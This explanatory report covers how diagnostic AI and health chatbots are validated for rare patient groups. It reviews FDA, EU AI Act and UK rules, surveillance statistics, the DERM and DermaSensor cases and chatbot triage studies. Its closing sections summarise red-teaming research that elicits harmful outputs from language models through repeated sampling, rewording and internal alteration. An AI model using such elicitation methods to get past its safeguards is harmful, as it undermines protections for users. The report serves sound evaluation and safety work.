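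The software's intended use determines which rare groups the evidence should cover. If a manufacturer says that its software is for adults with a suspicious skin lesion, that includes adults with dark skin and adults with an unusual melanoma, so the evidence should support use in both. But the regulation does not specify how many cases are needed, and two notified bodies could reasonably disagree about whether 12 are enough. The instructions must state the target patients, any contraindications and the remaining risks. Manufacturers must also keep collecting clinical data after release.

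#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds more specific rules on data. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if it needs an outside assessment, as most diagnostic software does. Under Article 10, the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people the system will be used on, and reflect the setting where it will be used. Developers must check the data for biases that could harm people's health and identify any gaps.

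The Act requires manufacturers to test a system before release against measures and thresholds they have set in advance, but it does not specify the thresholds. The instructions must give the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. A manufacturer could argue that reporting a result from 12 cases is not appropriate because the result is too uncertain.

"Sufficiently representative" is also an awkward standard for rare conditions, because testing on them usually requires an enriched test set, which deliberately contains a higher share of cases than the population does. The most sensible reading is that the data should include enough people from each relevant group to answer the question, with the proportions corrected afterwards where necessary. The Act's reference to suitable statistical properties seems to allow this.

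Technical standards could settle such questions, but they are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. A manufacturer that follows the finished standards will be legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements.

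#### What changed in 2026

These delays were one reason the EU postponed the rules. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, moved the start of the high-risk requirements for medical devices to 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Article 10 is therefore part of a law already in force, but manufacturers of diagnostic AI do not yet have to comply with it.

Older products may be exempt for longer. If a manufacturer has sold at least one unit of a model before the cut-off date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This spares manufacturers from retesting every old product, but it could also discourage improvements. For example, if a company retrained an exempt product on more images of dark skin and that counted as a significant change, the company would have to meet all the requirements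 for high-risk systems, while a competitor that left its product unchanged would not.

Another amendment makes subgroup testing easier. European privacy law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health records. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, with strict safeguards. The European Union has extended this permission to organisations that use these systems, which would include hospitals, and to developers of other kinds of AI. A hospital that suspects its software misses more disease in one ethnic group now has a clearer legal basis for checking, if the sensitive data are strictly necessary.

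The amending law also allows the European Commission to limit requirements of the AI Act where product law already gives equivalent protection. For medical devices, the Commission could reasonably remove duplicate paperwork. Removing Article 10 would be harder to justify, because the device regulation has no comparably detailed rule on whether an AI system's data represent its patients.

#### A proposal that could remove the AI Act's direct requirements

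The Act's role in medicine is still in dispute. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex. For most purposes, the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the Commission would have to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when adopting detailed rules under the device regulation, according to *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, by the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

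The amending law of July 2026 left medical devices in Section A, contrary to the Commission's proposal. But that proposal was part of a separate revision of the device rules, which was still pending that month. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects lawmakers to settle how the two laws fit together mainly through that revision (*AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026).

The German Medical Association (2026) objected to the move, warning of legal uncertainty and reduced patient safety. It asked legislators to drop the change or copy the Act's high-risk requirements into the device regulation. Copying them would give manufacturers a single set of rules and keep the requirement for representative data. Legislators have already done something similar for machinery, which the July law moved to Section B. They ordered the Commission to write matching safety requirements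 into the machinery rules by August 2028, which is considerably stronger than a duty to take requirements "into account".

### Britain's position

Britain has no equivalent of the FDA's order or the AI Act. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older European directives, require a device to perform as its manufacturer intends, with risks that are acceptable given its benefits. The regulations are binding, but set no minimum sensitivity and do not name subgroups for testing. Great Britain accepts many devices that carry a CE mark, so a product tested to European rules can often go on sale there without a separate British assessment.

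In September 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which enforces the regulations, launched a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. Officials from the agency and the FDA spoke at a conference in Boston in October 2026 about developing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026). For now, a manufacturer preparing a British study will find more specific advice on rare groups in the American and European documents.

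### How the rules compare

| | Legal force | Testing of rare groups | Minimum sensitivity | Evidence after release | Disclosure of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA order on skin lesions | Binding | Analysis by age, body site, skin type and other relevant factors | 90% for lesions likely to spread, or a justification | Can supply part of the required evidence | Required in the labelling |
| FDA draft guidance | Advice | Recommended for relevant groups | None | Advice on monitoring | Recommended |
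| EU device regulation | Binding | Depends on the intended patients | None | Adds to the evidence before release | Target patients, contraindications and remaining risks |
| EU AI Act | Binding for devices from August 2028 | Data must represent the groups the system is for | None; the manufacturer sets its own thresholds | Adds to testing before release | Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" |
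| British regulations | Binding | No specific rule | None | Adds to the evidence before release | Contraindications and precautions |

None of these rules would automatically block the release of the hypothetical device that found 7 of 12 melanomas in darker skin. The FDA's order would inform doctors most, because it would require the labelling to include that result. Under the AI Act, the manufacturer would have to look for the gap but would have more freedom in how to describe it.

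Few manufacturers could prove that they met the 90% minimum in every subgroup, although requiring it would be an obvious improvement. Even if a device detected every melanoma, its study would have to include 35 melanomas in darker skin for the lower limit of the confidence interval to reach 90%. At the rate DermaSensor's main study found such lesions, that would take about 2,900 participants. For the rarest subtypes, no feasible study before release would be large enough.

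A more practical rule would require manufacturers to state the number of cases in each important subgroup, including disease subtypes, and to publish the results however few cases there were. If there were too few, the regulator could set a deadline for further evidence and narrow the device's intended use if the manufacturer missed it. The FDA's order already includes most of this, but it lists no disease subtypes and leaves open what happens to the claim for a subgroup if the follow-up study never includes enough cases.

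## Watching for rare failures after release

When no study before release can include enough patients with a rare subtype, the remaining evidence has to come from everyday use. Post-market surveillance means collecting and acting on evidence about a device after it is on sale. It can cover far more patients than any study, but this helps only if someone finds out which patients the software got wrong.

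### How long a rare failure can stay hidden

Suppose software makes a particular serious error once in every 10,000 uses. The chance of at least one error in n uses is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 30,000 uses (the rule of three). If staff notice and report one error in twenty, there will be an average of one report per 200,000 uses. A 95% chance of at least one report then takes about 600,000 uses, during which the software will make about 60 errors. An investigator who wants three similar reports before suspecting a pattern would need about 1.26 million uses for a 95% chance of receiving them.

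A hospital that uses the software 50,000 times a year would take 12 years to reach 600,000 uses. A hundred such hospitals would together take about six weeks, but someone could connect their reports of an error only if the reports all went to the same place and described the error in enough detail.

One error in 10,000 uses may also mean that the software misses every patient with a subtype that affects one person in 10,000.

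An absence of reports is weak evidence of safety. With no reports after 100,000 uses, the true rate of reports could be as high as 3 in 100,000. If staff report one error in twenty, the error rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,700. If they report one in a hundred, it could be as high as about 1 in 330. The share of errors that staff report is usually unknown.

### Why missed diagnoses are hard to see

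Doctors tend to discover false alarms because they check the patient and find nothing. When software misses a disease, no alarm prompts a check, and the patient goes home. Doctors at another hospital may diagnose the disease months later without knowing that software had examined the patient. If a doctor also overlooked the disease at the first visit, the hospital will probably record the error as the doctor's.

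DermaSensor's main study avoided this problem because doctors took a biopsy of every lesion. The biopsies showed that 10 of the 291 "Monitor" results (3.4%) were wrong. In ordinary use, a doctor who accepts a "Monitor" result has no reason to take a biopsy, so those ten cancers would have gone unnoticed until the lesions changed. According to the FDA's summary in Innolitics' *DEN230008*, a false negative in real-world use counts as an adverse event, but doctors can report only the ones they discover.

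### What each method can catch

| Method | Rare failures it can catch | Rare failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Striking errors that staff notice at once | Missed diagnoses that emerge late or elsewhere |
| Required follow-up study | Misses in a group that the study deliberately recruits | Failures in groups with only a few participants |
| Registry linkage | Missed cases that any doctor later diagnoses | Diseases without a registry, and cases nobody ever diagnoses |
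| Audit of random negatives | Misses that are fairly common among unflagged patients | Very rare misses, and those the auditor cannot see either |
| Drift monitoring | A new camera or scanner that upsets the scores of many patients | A failure confined to a small group |

#### Incident reports and recalls

The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, and doctors and patients can report others voluntarily. One well-described report can expose a fault that nobody had thought to test for, such as software that attaches a result to the wrong patient. But the reports don't include how many times people used the device, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them alone. Reports that leave out the patient's skin type or disease subtype are also little help in finding groups of patients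 for whom the device works poorly.

A recall is the manufacturer's response to a known defect. For software, it may only mean that users install a correction. Recalls work well for faults that someone can reproduce. A slightly lower sensitivity for a rare cancer is harder to recognise as a defect, so a device with no recalls could still have it.

#### Linking results to a registry

Registry linkage does not depend on anyone suspecting the software. Investigators match the people it cleared against a list of everyone later diagnosed with the disease. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) suggests England's national cancer registry as a source of this kind of data for a skin-cancer system. (NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the British health service on which treatments and devices to use.)

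For skin cancer, investigators need the body site in both records, because a melanoma on the back does not show that the software was wrong about a mole on the arm. They also have to choose how long after the scan to keep looking for a diagnosis. If they stop after three months, they will miss many slow-growing cancers, but if they continue for five years, they will count some that did not exist at the time of the scan. Hospitals should record each patient's skin type when they use the software, since a registry is unlikely to contain it.

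#### Auditing patients the software cleared

In an audit, specialists re-examine a random sample of patients the AI did not flag. If one in 1,000 of these patients has the disease, the specialists must check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case. If one in 10,000 has it, they must check about 30,000, which few hospitals could afford.

Auditors can learn more about a small group of patients by sampling it more heavily. Suppose 300 of 100,000 unflagged patients have dark skin. A random sample of 1,000 would include about three of them. Checking all 300 would take less than a third of the work and reveal far more about that group. Auditors should also use better evidence than the original image where possible, because a second reader may miss the same faint cancer.

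#### Drift monitoring

Drift is a change over time in the patients, equipment or software results. It is easy to monitor because a hospital can track the average score or the number of alarms without knowing any diagnoses. If a new scanner doubles the alarm rate, the hospital will see the change within days.

A change in the yearly number of alarms will not reveal a rare failure. Suppose software flags 10% of 50,000 patients a year, or 5,000 people, and then stops recognising a subtype that affects one patient in 10,000. The yearly number of alarms falls by five, but chance can easily move it by 130 in either direction.

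The FDA's advisory panel raised drift as a risk of skin-lesion devices. According to the Federal Register, the agency replied that MelaFind and Nevisense have fixed algorithms, which do not change with use. But a fixed algorithm can still lose accuracy if the patients change or staff use the device differently. The FDA did accept that doctors' accuracy with a device may change over time. One way to watch for this is to track how often doctors disagree with the software, as NICE suggests. A falling rate needs investigation because it could mean either that the software has improved or that doctors have stopped questioning it.

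### The timetable for follow-up studies

The binding text of the FDA's March 2026 order on devices for dermatologists lets a follow-up study's protocol set its deadlines. In its reply to comments, the FDA gave the dates it generally expects.

| Step | Expected timing |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer submits a protocol | Within 30 days of clearance |
| FDA and manufacturer agree on it | Within 90 days of clearance |
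| First participant enrols | Within 6 months of protocol approval |
| 20% of participants enrolled | Within 12 months of approval |
| 50% enrolled | Within 24 months of approval |
| All enrolled | Within 36 months of approval |
| Final report | 3 months after the last follow-up visit |

A manufacturer that uses all the time allowed would deliver its final report about three and a half years after clearance, or later if participants need follow-up visits. It would send progress reports every year and, if it missed a milestone, extra enrolment reports every six months.

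These milestones count all participants together. A study could enrol everyone on time and still include only two melanomas in dark skin. The protocol for a study meant to fill gaps in the evidence should also set milestones for the number of cases in each group where cases are scarce.

Delays are common in other follow-up studies. The FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* lists studies the agency has ordered under a general legal power, for products ranging from insulin software to jaw implants. In a copy from June 2026, 12 of the 21 active orders had a study marked "Delayed", including one from 2018. This share overstates how often studies run late, because delayed studies stay on the active list longer than punctual ones. Still, the missing evidence may arrive late.

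### DermaSensor's follow-up study

The follow-up study that the FDA required of DermaSensor must cover groups representative of the US population, including groups that had few melanomas in the earlier studies. The company launched the device in the United States in May 2024. The study began on 8 October 2024, according to BiotechHunter's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study*, a copy of the public trial record. It is due to finish collecting its main data in April 2027 and to end in September 2027, more than three years after the launch.

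DecenTrialz's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study* lists a planned enrollment of 396 participants at two sites, one in Florida and one in North Carolina. Both sites were recruiting when the underlying record was last updated, in October 2024. DermaSensor did not include the study among the key evidence in its November 2025 compendium.

The study measures how well the device and the investigators detect melanoma in people aged 40 or over who have a lesion that might be melanoma. People of any ethnic group can take part, but the entry criteria set no target for skin type. They also exclude lesions on the palms, on the soles and under the nails, so the study will not fill that gap.

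If melanomas and severely atypical moles in skin types IV to VI are as common as in the main study, 396 participants would include about five. The number could be higher because the new study includes only lesions that might be melanoma, and the two sites may be recruiting more people with dark skin than the public record suggests. If there are five and the device flags them all, the combined result from both studies would be 15 out of 17, with a 95% interval from 66% to 97%. That would be somewhat better than the present 10 out of 12, but still too imprecise to show that the device is safe to rely on for these patients.

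The study is not in the FDA's database of ordered studies, presumably because the requirement came with the De Novo authorisation and not from a separate order. Doctors therefore cannot check there whether the study is on time.

### DERM in the British health service

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, has a more independent role than DermaSensor. After a GP urgently refers a patient for suspected skin cancer, staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a doctor looking at the photograph. If DERM suspects cancer or a precancerous condition, a dermatologist reviews the case.

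#### What the surveillance results show

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) describes company data on DERM from April 2020 to November 2023, covering 85,955 lesions in 72,390 people. Sensitivity was 97% for skin cancer and 95% for melanoma. However, the usable evidence was limited to the 27,747 lesions (32%) that had been assessed by a recent version of DERM and had a usable final outcome. The reported sensitivity could be too high if missed cancers were less likely than detected ones to have a recorded outcome.

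McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues report in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence* that DERM had a negative predictive value of 99.5% for all skin cancers and 99.9% for melanoma. Only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, so clearing lesions at random would already give a negative predictive value of about 94% for all skin cancers. At the reported rates, DERM would miss about 500 cancers, including about 100 melanomas, in 100,000 negative results.

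Doctors also miss cancers, and DERM compares fairly well with them. In one study that NICE examined, DERM's sensitivity was 94.0%, against 97.0% for dermatologists working from photographs, a difference of probably two cancers out of 67. In another, the figures were 96.0% for DERM and 93.8% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. Neither study tested whether DERM was equivalent to the doctors, but NICE found no evidence that it was less sensitive.

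NICE cites an estimate that adding a second read by a health professional could raise sensitivity from 95% to around 98%, which would prevent more than half of the misses. It would also take up much of the time DERM is supposed to save, because second readers at two hospital trusts overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM recommended.

The price list includes a small discount for sharing results. A hospital whose own staff review cases pays £38.20 per referral, or £35.90 if it sends the biopsy results to the company. These results help show which flagged cases were cancer, but patients whom DERM clears rarely have a biopsy, so the data mostly cover the cases it flagged. Finding the cancers it missed requires linking patient records to a cancer registry.

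The rarest skin cancers are even harder to monitor. DERM can label a lesion as one of three cancers, a few precancerous or atypical conditions, or benign. It has no label for dermatofibrosarcoma protuberans, the rare tumour mentioned earlier. A patient with this tumour will get a dermatologist's review only if DERM mistakes it for another condition that leads to one. DERM's overall sensitivity of 97% does not measure how often that happens.

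#### What NICE concluded about black and brown skin

NICE decided in May 2025 that hospitals could use DERM for three years while the company gathered more evidence. It required a health professional to review each case involving a person with black or brown skin. An independent group assessing the evidence for NICE had noted that DERM missed no cancers in the company's recent data on skin types V and VI, which suggested that it was as accurate as in white skin. The committee said there was too little data to be sure. One of the two studies comparing DERM with dermatologists had no participants with black skin, and in the other they made up 1% of participants.

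A rough calculation supports the committee's caution. Fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups, according to organisations that NICE consulted. If 6% of the 27,747 usable lesions were cancers, these patients would account for about eight at most. Even if DERM found all eight, the lower confidence limit for its sensitivity would be only 68%. To raise that limit to 90%, DERM would have to find 35 such cancers without missing any, which would require about 117,000 lesions with known outcomes. If only a third of results remained usable, DERM would have to assess about 360,000 lesions.

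That number is large but feasible, since Skin Analytics says DERM has already assessed over 230,000 patients in the UK. The main obstacle is recording skin type and following up the patients DERM clears. The committee's clinical experts recommended measuring skin colour with an instrument instead of the Fitzpatrick scale.

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* makes the stronger claim that DERM performs similarly in black and brown skin and in the broader population. It still recommends a second read for these patients throughout the three years. The second read protects patients and audits every negative result in the group with the least evidence. The audit is incomplete because a doctor looking at the same photograph may miss the same cancer, especially in dark skin.

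In March 2026, NICE revised its evidence plan so that a direct comparison between DERM and dermatologists working from photographs is no longer essential, but evidence on skin types V and VI still is. NICE says it cannot recommend routine use without that evidence, and it can withdraw its current guidance if data collection falls behind. These conditions give the company a much stronger reason to collect the data than a warning on a label would.

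### Reducing oversight in stages

NHS England advises hospitals to start using DERM with a second read and to drop the second read once they have "local confidence" in how they are using it. NHS England does not specify how many cases this should take.

In a hypothetical scheme with fixed review thresholds, an AI system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

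If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be nearly 3%. At that rate, the system would make about 12 errors in the next 400 patients, who could start treatment before anyone reviewed the decision. Even if the physician finds no errors in all 500 prescriptions, the true rate could still be 0.6%.

Rarer errors will probably not appear during these stages. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of occurring in the first 100 patients and a 39% chance in the first 500. An error that affects one in 10,000 has a 5% chance of occurring in the first 500. The weekly sample adds little unless it is large. If the physician checked 20 prescriptions a week, a year of checks would have about a 65% chance of including a one-in-1,000 error and a 10% chance for a one-in-10,000 error.

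This may be a reasonable amount of checking for acne creams, because most mistakes would do limited harm and the short list of treatments rules out the most dangerous errors. The same amount would be far too little for software that decides which patients with a suspicious mole can go home.

The stages also count patients regardless of who they are, so the first 500 might include nobody with very dark skin, or nobody with a rare condition that resembles acne. NICE's approach to DERM is better here because hospitals continue full review for the group with little evidence even after they stop reviewing everyone else. The acne scheme could similarly require a set number of reviewed cases in each important group. It would also need a rule for returning to full review when a physician finds a serious error.

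### When the software changes

This counting assumes the software stays the same. Suppose a company releases a new version every six months, and hospitals use each version 100,000 times in total. If an error occurs once in 10,000 uses and one in twenty errors is reported, the chance of at least one report before the next version is only 39%. If reports don't record the version, investigators can blame the new version for an old fault or overlook a fault that the update introduced.

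Updates can change performance a great deal. During an early deployment at two British hospitals, Skin Analytics replaced one version of DERM with another. Sensitivity for melanoma was at least 95% with both versions, but the share of benign lesions that DERM correctly cleared rose from 41–49% to 70–73%, so an average across the two versions would have been inaccurate for both.

An update can also introduce new failures without changing average performance. Suppose an old version and a new one each find 950 of 1,000 stored cancers. The new version might find 20 that the old one missed, and miss 20 that the old one found. If most of those 20 new misses were the same rare subtype, the update would have made the software dangerous for those patients without changing its overall sensitivity. Manufacturers should run each new version on stored cases, especially all known past failures, and examine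 the cases where the two versions give different results. DermaSensor could do this with stored light measurements, as long as the hardware stayed the same.

#### Predetermined change control plans

The FDA reviews a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan sets out which changes the manufacturer may make without a new clearance, how it will test them, and what results a new version must achieve. The March 2026 order does not cover algorithms that keep learning during use, which the FDA says would very likely raise new questions of safety and effectiveness.

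A plan for the invented pneumothorax software might allow retraining on X-rays from new hospitals but not a change from adult patients to children. A new version would have to maintain the software's overall sensitivity and specificity and pass separate tests on small pneumothoraces, patients lying down and patients with bullae. If it failed any of them, the manufacturer would keep the old version.

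Repeated testing on the same rare cases gradually weakens such a plan. A version with a true sensitivity of 90% has a 2.5% chance of detecting all 35 cases in a test set. If the manufacturer tries ten such versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one detects all 35 is 22%. Real versions tend to make similar errors, so the chance is probably lower, but the plan should still limit the number of attempts and add new cases regularly.

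A plan can also require a trial period in which the new version runs alongside the old one, but doctors see only the old version's results. Specialists review the cases where the two versions disagree. This review finds many faults before they can affect care. It cannot find a cancer that both versions miss, so the hospital still has to follow up the patients both versions cleared.

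## Applying these practices to general AI systems

General AI systems have no single defined task. They include chatbots, which answer questions in text, and agents, which also take actions such as running programs or filling in web forms. Millions of people ask these systems for medical advice, so rare diagnostic failures are no longer confined to medical devices. Some practices for testing devices work on general systems with little change, but others depend on conditions that these systems don't meet.

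### What clinical validation relies on

The first condition is a stated use. Testers choose which patients to recruit based on a device's intended use, but most chatbots and agents will attempt almost anything a user asks. The uses of health chatbots are only slightly better defined. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, partly to advise people how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people use such products for triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) even when the products carry a disclaimer that they are not for diagnosis.

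Testers also need a population of cases to sample from. A chatbot's developer can use its records of past conversations, but outside testers can rarely see them. Agents are harder to sample because each case also includes the files, websites and other software the agent was working with.

Not every question has a single correct answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted two levels of urgency for half of their 60 cases. When a user describes symptoms vaguely, the best reply may be a question. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, counts asking for the missing information as the right answer in these cases. Testers can often check whether an agent succeeded at a task, but it is harder to check whether every step was acceptable.

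Outside testers cannot be sure that an AI system stays the same while they test it. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots through their public websites. The researchers could check the model names but not the exact versions, hidden instructions or settings, and the companies could change any of these without notice. Even an unchanged chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

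The last condition is a trained user. A radiologist can overrule a bad alarm, but *CARE-Bench* cites a survey in which 36% of adults had basic or below-basic health literacy. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which chatbots working alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, while members of the public using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%. The chatbots were from 2024, but a more accurate model would not necessarily close this gap, because it arises in the conversation between the user and the chatbot.

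### Health chatbots and urgent cases

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 patient descriptions and gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. For each version, the system chose one of four levels of urgency. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

Those 64 answers came from only four descriptions, two of a severe asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Treating the answers as independent gives an interval of 40% to 63%. But answers to versions of the same description tend to agree. With the correction given earlier for repeated images, the 64 answers carry about as much information as six independent ones, which widens the interval to roughly 20% to 82%. Even this wider interval applies only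 to these two diseases.

A further test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, produced no such errors in 128 answers. The product may therefore handle classic emergencies well but miss less obvious ones, a pattern that an average would hide.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 descriptions to six other models. They first used the original format. They then rewrote each description as a patient might write it and let the models reply freely. Finally, they kept the rewritten descriptions but required a one-letter answer. The table shows how many answers to the four emergencies recommended the emergency department.

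| Emergency | ChatGPT Health | Six models, original format | Patient's words, free reply | Patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12* | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12* | 12 of 12 |

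*Two AI graders classified the free replies and sometimes disagreed.

The six models' miss rate was 17% in the original format, 50% when they replied freely and 21% when they answered with one letter. All the free replies counted as misses recommended care within 48 hours, and many told the patient to go to the emergency department if a home test was abnormal. A physician reviewed 23 of the free replies, chosen to include many hard cases, and rated 20 as safe.

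The misses may not be only an artefact of scoring. Each format produced new replies, so the models may really have given less urgent advice when they could write freely. On a different asthma case, the format had the opposite effect, and GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 one-letter answers but in all 25 free replies. The models did badly in every format when asthma was described by symptoms alone, but the reviewing physician doubted that this case needed the emergency department. Neither 17% nor 52% is a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies.

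Xiao and colleagues used many more emergencies, with 50 of their 150 questions about breathing problems calling for immediate emergency care. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended an acceptable level of care for 42 of the 50 (84%, interval 71% to 92%), Gemini 3.5 Flash for 36 and Grok 4.1 for 31. They asked each question again about ten days later, and clinical consistency between the two answers ranged from 85% for Grok to 94% for ChatGPT.

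A chatbot's reported confidence gives little warning of these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots underestimated the urgency of an emergency 23 times and reported high confidence every time. They reported high confidence in 96% of all ratings. Similarly, the models in AdversarialAnatomyBench almost never answered "unsure".

#### Changing one detail

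Matched pairs are easier to make for chatbots than for scans, because testers can change one sentence and leave the rest alone. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health the case of a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. It displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that added normal results. The laboratory results had no bearing on his risk of suicide, so this is strong evidence of a fault, even though it concerns one patient.

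*Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) applied the same method to the way people ask about cancer treatments. The share of single replies that were unsafe was 8.2% when the question agreed with the medical evidence and 21.2% when it went against the evidence. Most of the models were old, so the rates are probably out of date, but the method would work equally well on new models.

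### Scoring the worst of several answers

A patient usually sees one answer, which may be worse than the chatbot's average. OpenAI's HealthBench measures this risk with worst-of-k scoring, in which testers collect k replies to each test conversation, keep only the lowest score, and average these scores over all the conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create the benchmark's 5,000 health conversations, and GPT-4.1 grades each reply against criteria the doctors wrote.

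According to the news site TechRound, the worst score among 16 replies could be a third below the average. OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.60, so a score a third lower would be 0.40. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that models remained unreliable in emergencies and at seeking missing context.

The method makes occasional failures much easier to see. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a question 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 replies is dangerous is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. The score always falls or stays level as the number of replies, k, rises, so testers have to publish k and should not compare results with different values of k.

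Worst-of-k scoring does not replace a search for unusual patients, because it samples more replies without adding cases. Sixteen replies to each of 5,000 conversations make 80,000 replies, but a disease missing from those conversations remains untested. If a chatbot gives the same wrong answer every time, its worst score also equals its average, so comparing the two does not reveal the error.

Later tests have adapted the idea. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) collected ten answers to each of 74 dental cases and calculated how the worst score fell as the number of answers considered rose from one to ten. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) looked for the worst reply within a conversation. GPT-5's best reply averaged 87.6 out of 100, and its worst averaged 39.1. About one in six of its conversations contained both a fully correct reply and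 a completely wrong one. Llama 3.3 70B was the most consistent model, but its best replies averaged only 59.0, so consistency alone is a poor goal.

OpenAI has also released *HealthBench Professional*, which covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. Its examples were chosen partly because they were difficult for current models. Like an enriched test set, it is useful for comparing models on hard cases, but its scores do not estimate how often models fail in everyday work.

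### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

If a chatbot gives safe answers to all 1,000 test questions, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, or 300 failures in 100,000 questions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each question by estimating the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A question that produced a safe answer once might produce an unsafe answer in 1 of every 200 attempts.

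They then extrapolate from the riskiest questions. If p is a question's probability of producing the behaviour, its score is

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that among the highest scores the logarithm of the share of questions scoring above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores. To forecast the riskiest of n questions, they find the score that a share 1/n of questions would exceed:

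ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the riskiest question's probability. Suppose p is 0.1% for the riskiest of 100 questions and 1% for the riskiest of 1,000. The factor is then two-thirds, and the forecast is 4.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

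Those tests mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per request and searched them for a key word. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

The method has not been tried on forecasts for more than 1,000 times as many questions as were tested, and it assumes that future questions resemble the test questions. Testers could apply it to 1,000 descriptions of heart attacks without chest pain and forecast how badly a system would do on the worst of 100,000 similar descriptions, but the forecast would not cover a disease that none of the 1,000 patients had.

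#### Successors in 2026

Sampling thousands of answers to every question takes a lot of computing power. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of samples needed by altering a model internally so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the altered model. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one-hundredth. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly.

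They also found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Harmless-looking changes in wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A tester who asks each medical question only once or in only one wording could therefore miss a serious risk.

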